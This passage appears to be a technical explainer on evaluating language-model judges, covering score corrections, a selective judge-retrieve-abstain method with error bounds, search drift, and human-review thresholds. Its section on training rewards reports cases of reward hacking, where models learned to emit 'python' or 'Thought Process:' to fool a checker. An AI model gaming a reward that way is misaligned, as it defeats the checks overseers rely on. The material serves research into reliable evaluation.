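The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. The quantity a + r − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

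PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ(judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the sample)

The multiplier λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, which leaves the human score almost unchanged. In the biology test, only PPI++ put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

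Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because the basic version of this approach gives wrong results if the share of right answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set, which is a real risk with old labels. An auditor can avoid this by labelling a fresh random sample of each model's own answers, and PPI++ is then the safer choice. A report should also give *a*, *r* and J for each model, with intervals. If J is low or differs clearly between models, the ranking is doubtful whichever formula produced it.

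### Answering from memory, searching or abstaining

Correcting a score doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which Badshah and colleagues released in August 2026, is a method for deciding which verdicts to keep:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty is at or below a threshold t₁, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, a program searches the web for the question as worded and gives the judge the top three results. The judge rules again, and the new verdict stands if its uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, t₂.
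3. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the case is marked for a person.

The uncertainty is calculated from the probability P that the judge assigns to the verdict "True": −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). It is zero when P is 0 or 1 and highest when P is 0.5. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the method doesn't work with every judge.

A program chooses the thresholds using answers whose correctness is already known. The user sets a target, such as at most 20% errors among the verdicts kept. The program then tries pairs of thresholds and picks the pair that keeps the most verdicts while meeting the target.

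The observed error rate isn't enough for this, because it could be low by luck. The method therefore uses a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose a pair of thresholds keeps 500 verdicts, of which 80 (16%) are wrong. The 95% upper bound is the error rate R that satisfies

Σₖ₌₀⁸⁰ C(500, k) Rᵏ(1 − R)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

The upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing 80 or fewer errors in 500 verdicts. That bound is about 19%, so the pair meets a 20% target. With 16 errors in 100 verdicts, the observed rate is still 16%, but the bound is about 23%, so the pair misses the target.

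Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They repeatedly split the answers at random, using one half to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The table shows what the paper calls coverage, the share of Qwen3-8B's verdicts that were kept at a 20% target.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B's answers: memory only | Qwen3-8B's answers: search allowed | Llama-3.1-70B's answers: memory only | Llama-3.1-70B's answers: search allowed |
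|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

The average error rate among the kept verdicts stayed at or below the target in every setting. But a 20% target is lenient. With search, Qwen3-8B correctly judged 84% of its own TriviaQA answers and 88% of its PopQA answers without abstaining, so it met the target while keeping every verdict. At a 5% target, it kept 12% of its verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none on the other three datasets.

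Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain in coverage to the evidence, but one of their controls suggests that evidence explains only part of it. They gave the judge the instructions for ruling on search results but no results. It kept 57% of its HotpotQA verdicts at the 20% target, compared with 5% when judging from memory and 74% with real results. The 7% reported in the paper's text for the best control without search leaves out this control. Perhaps the instructions alone make a judge less willing to accept an answer without evidence.

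Search also made the judge less certain in 14% of cases on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on Natural Questions and 29% on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to snippets that are only partly relevant or that disagree. Greater uncertainty isn't always bad, since a judge that was confidently wrong should become less certain when it reads contrary evidence. But in some of these cases the judge abstains, so the search uses resources without producing a verdict.

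A better measure of uncertainty can make many more verdicts usable. When the researchers trained an add-on to predict from the judge's internal state whether its verdict was right, coverage on HotpotQA at a 10% target rose from 4% to 44%.

### What the error guarantee leaves out

An "error" in these results is a disagreement with another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each candidate answer with the reference answers. The guarantee therefore covers only agreement with Qwen2.5-7B, whose rulings may reflect its own mistakes or faults in the references. The choice of labels also greatly affected coverage, which was 56% with Qwen2.5-7B's labels and zero with exact match on Natural Questions, with Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% target.

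A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the program tries many pairs and picks the best one using the same data it uses to compute the bound. With 1,000 labelled answers, there can be up to a million pairs, and some will look good by chance.

Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that divides the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. Its guarantee survives the search for the best pair, but it keeps far fewer verdicts on the harder datasets. These are the results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers at a 20% target:

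| Dataset | Main version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |

The stricter version is more cautious than necessary because neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same verdicts, so the million chances of a lucky result are not independent. An auditor with enough labels can avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds with one part of the data and calculating the bound with another.

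Abstention can also bias the model's score, because a judge tends to abstain on difficult questions and the answers it does rule on aren't a fair sample. Suppose we keep the judge's verdicts on 74% of answers, and 55% of those answers are right after correcting for the judge's errors. If people grade the rest and find 40% right, the model's accuracy is 0.74 × 0.55 + 0.26 × 0.40, or about 51%, rather than the 55% from the kept verdicts alone.

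### When the search results change

The guarantee assumes that later searches will return evidence of the same quality. Badshah and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months after the first round, with Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge.

Many of the pages had changed. The researchers compared two lists of results by dividing the number of pages that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. Two lists of three pages that share two score 0.5. The average was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, so typically fewer than two of the three pages were the same.

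The old thresholds still worked. At the 20% target, the error rate on HotpotQA was 18% both times, and coverage fell from 74% to 72%. On TriviaQA, the error rate fell from 16% to 15% and coverage stayed at 100%.

This is reassuring for questions like these, most of which have answers that don't change within three months. It is less reassuring for questions about company officers or athletes' clubs, where an outdated page can be worse than none. Verdicts that changed in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the totals, as in the repeated runs of SAGE. Badshah and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds again whenever the task, the judge or the answering model changes, or the evidence becomes noticeably better or worse.

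### Verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the checker is a language-model judge, its mistakes affect which answers the model learns to give.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such mistakes, mostly in mathematics and code. They find that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors shrink the useful signal in proportion to a + r − 1, which also appears in the score correction. Training is then slower but often still works. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that such noise can mainly affect how fast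 a model learns.

False acceptances are more dangerous if the model can learn to cause them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened as if to introduce reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

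Even without such a loophole, false acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections. In a study of code generation in which a + r − 1 was 0.3 throughout, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. With a perfect checker it was 20.8.

Another study in the review found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. SAGE's best result on HotpotQA, about 85%, falls between these thresholds. They come from a different task, so they are only a rough guide.

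An error rate measured before training may also be too low. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a model in training also gets stronger, and its mistakes may become harder to catch.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of using search-based verdicts as rewards. A response received a reward of 1 if a Qwen3-32B judge found nothing in the retrieved documents that contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Claims that the documents don't mention therefore don't lower the reward, whereas SAGE tends to reject claims it can't confirm. A model could in principle earn the reward by inventing details so obscure that no page contradicts them.

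That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. The share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long responses fell by 39%, and the number of correct claims hardly changed. The evaluation required each claim to have support in a document, so it should have caught many invented details. On short questions, the model gave fewer wrong answers largely because it answered "I don't know" more often.

Several choices probably made the reward harder to exploit. The researchers used a known good response to find web pages for each prompt, dropped prompts with fewer than three documents, penalized the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and stopped training if its score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. A judge searching the open web for evidence on an unfamiliar question has none of these advantages.

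A reward based on the share of supported claims has a different problem, because a response with one safe sentence can get a perfect score. Such a reward therefore needs extra terms for detail and relevance, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a reward of this type also reduced false claims, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the simpler reward.

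Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which the checker was itself an agent, so it isn't known how reliable a judge like SAGE would be when used to train a model. Anyone who uses one this way should have people grade a sample of the highest-rewarded answers throughout training, because any judging errors the model learns to exploit will be concentrated there.

### When to send a case to a person

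Badshah and colleagues recommend treating SAGE's verdicts as a first pass and leaving consequential decisions to people. To decide which cases need review, an auditor can compare the cost of a person's time with the cost of a wrong verdict. Let *e* be the chance that the verdict is wrong, *h* the chance that a person would get it wrong, *H* the cost of the review and *L* the cost of a wrong verdict. Review is worthwhile when

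e > h + H/L

Suppose a human review costs $2 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time. If a false acceptance costs $50 and a false rejection costs $10, a person should check a verdict of "right" when its chance of being wrong is above 9%, and a verdict of "wrong" when it is above 25%.

In the ranking example, 24% of the answers that the judge accepts from model A are actually wrong, compared with 8% for model B. This share is (1 − r)(1 − p)/q. Of the answers the judge rejects, 6% to 7% are actually right for both models. A person should therefore check every answer from A that the judge accepts, but the other verdicts can be used without checking.

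*e* should come from labelled cases of the same kind, such as accepted answers on ambiguous questions, and a cautious auditor will use the upper bound instead of the observed rate. A person should review all cases in a group until it has enough labels, as well as any case in which the judge abstains, repeated runs disagree, or the evidence packet lacks the deciding fact.

People should also check a random sample of the verdicts that would otherwise be used without human review. If they find no errors in 59 verdicts, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is just under 5%. If the bound for any group rises above h + H/L, people should review all of that group's verdicts until the auditor has found the cause and set new thresholds.
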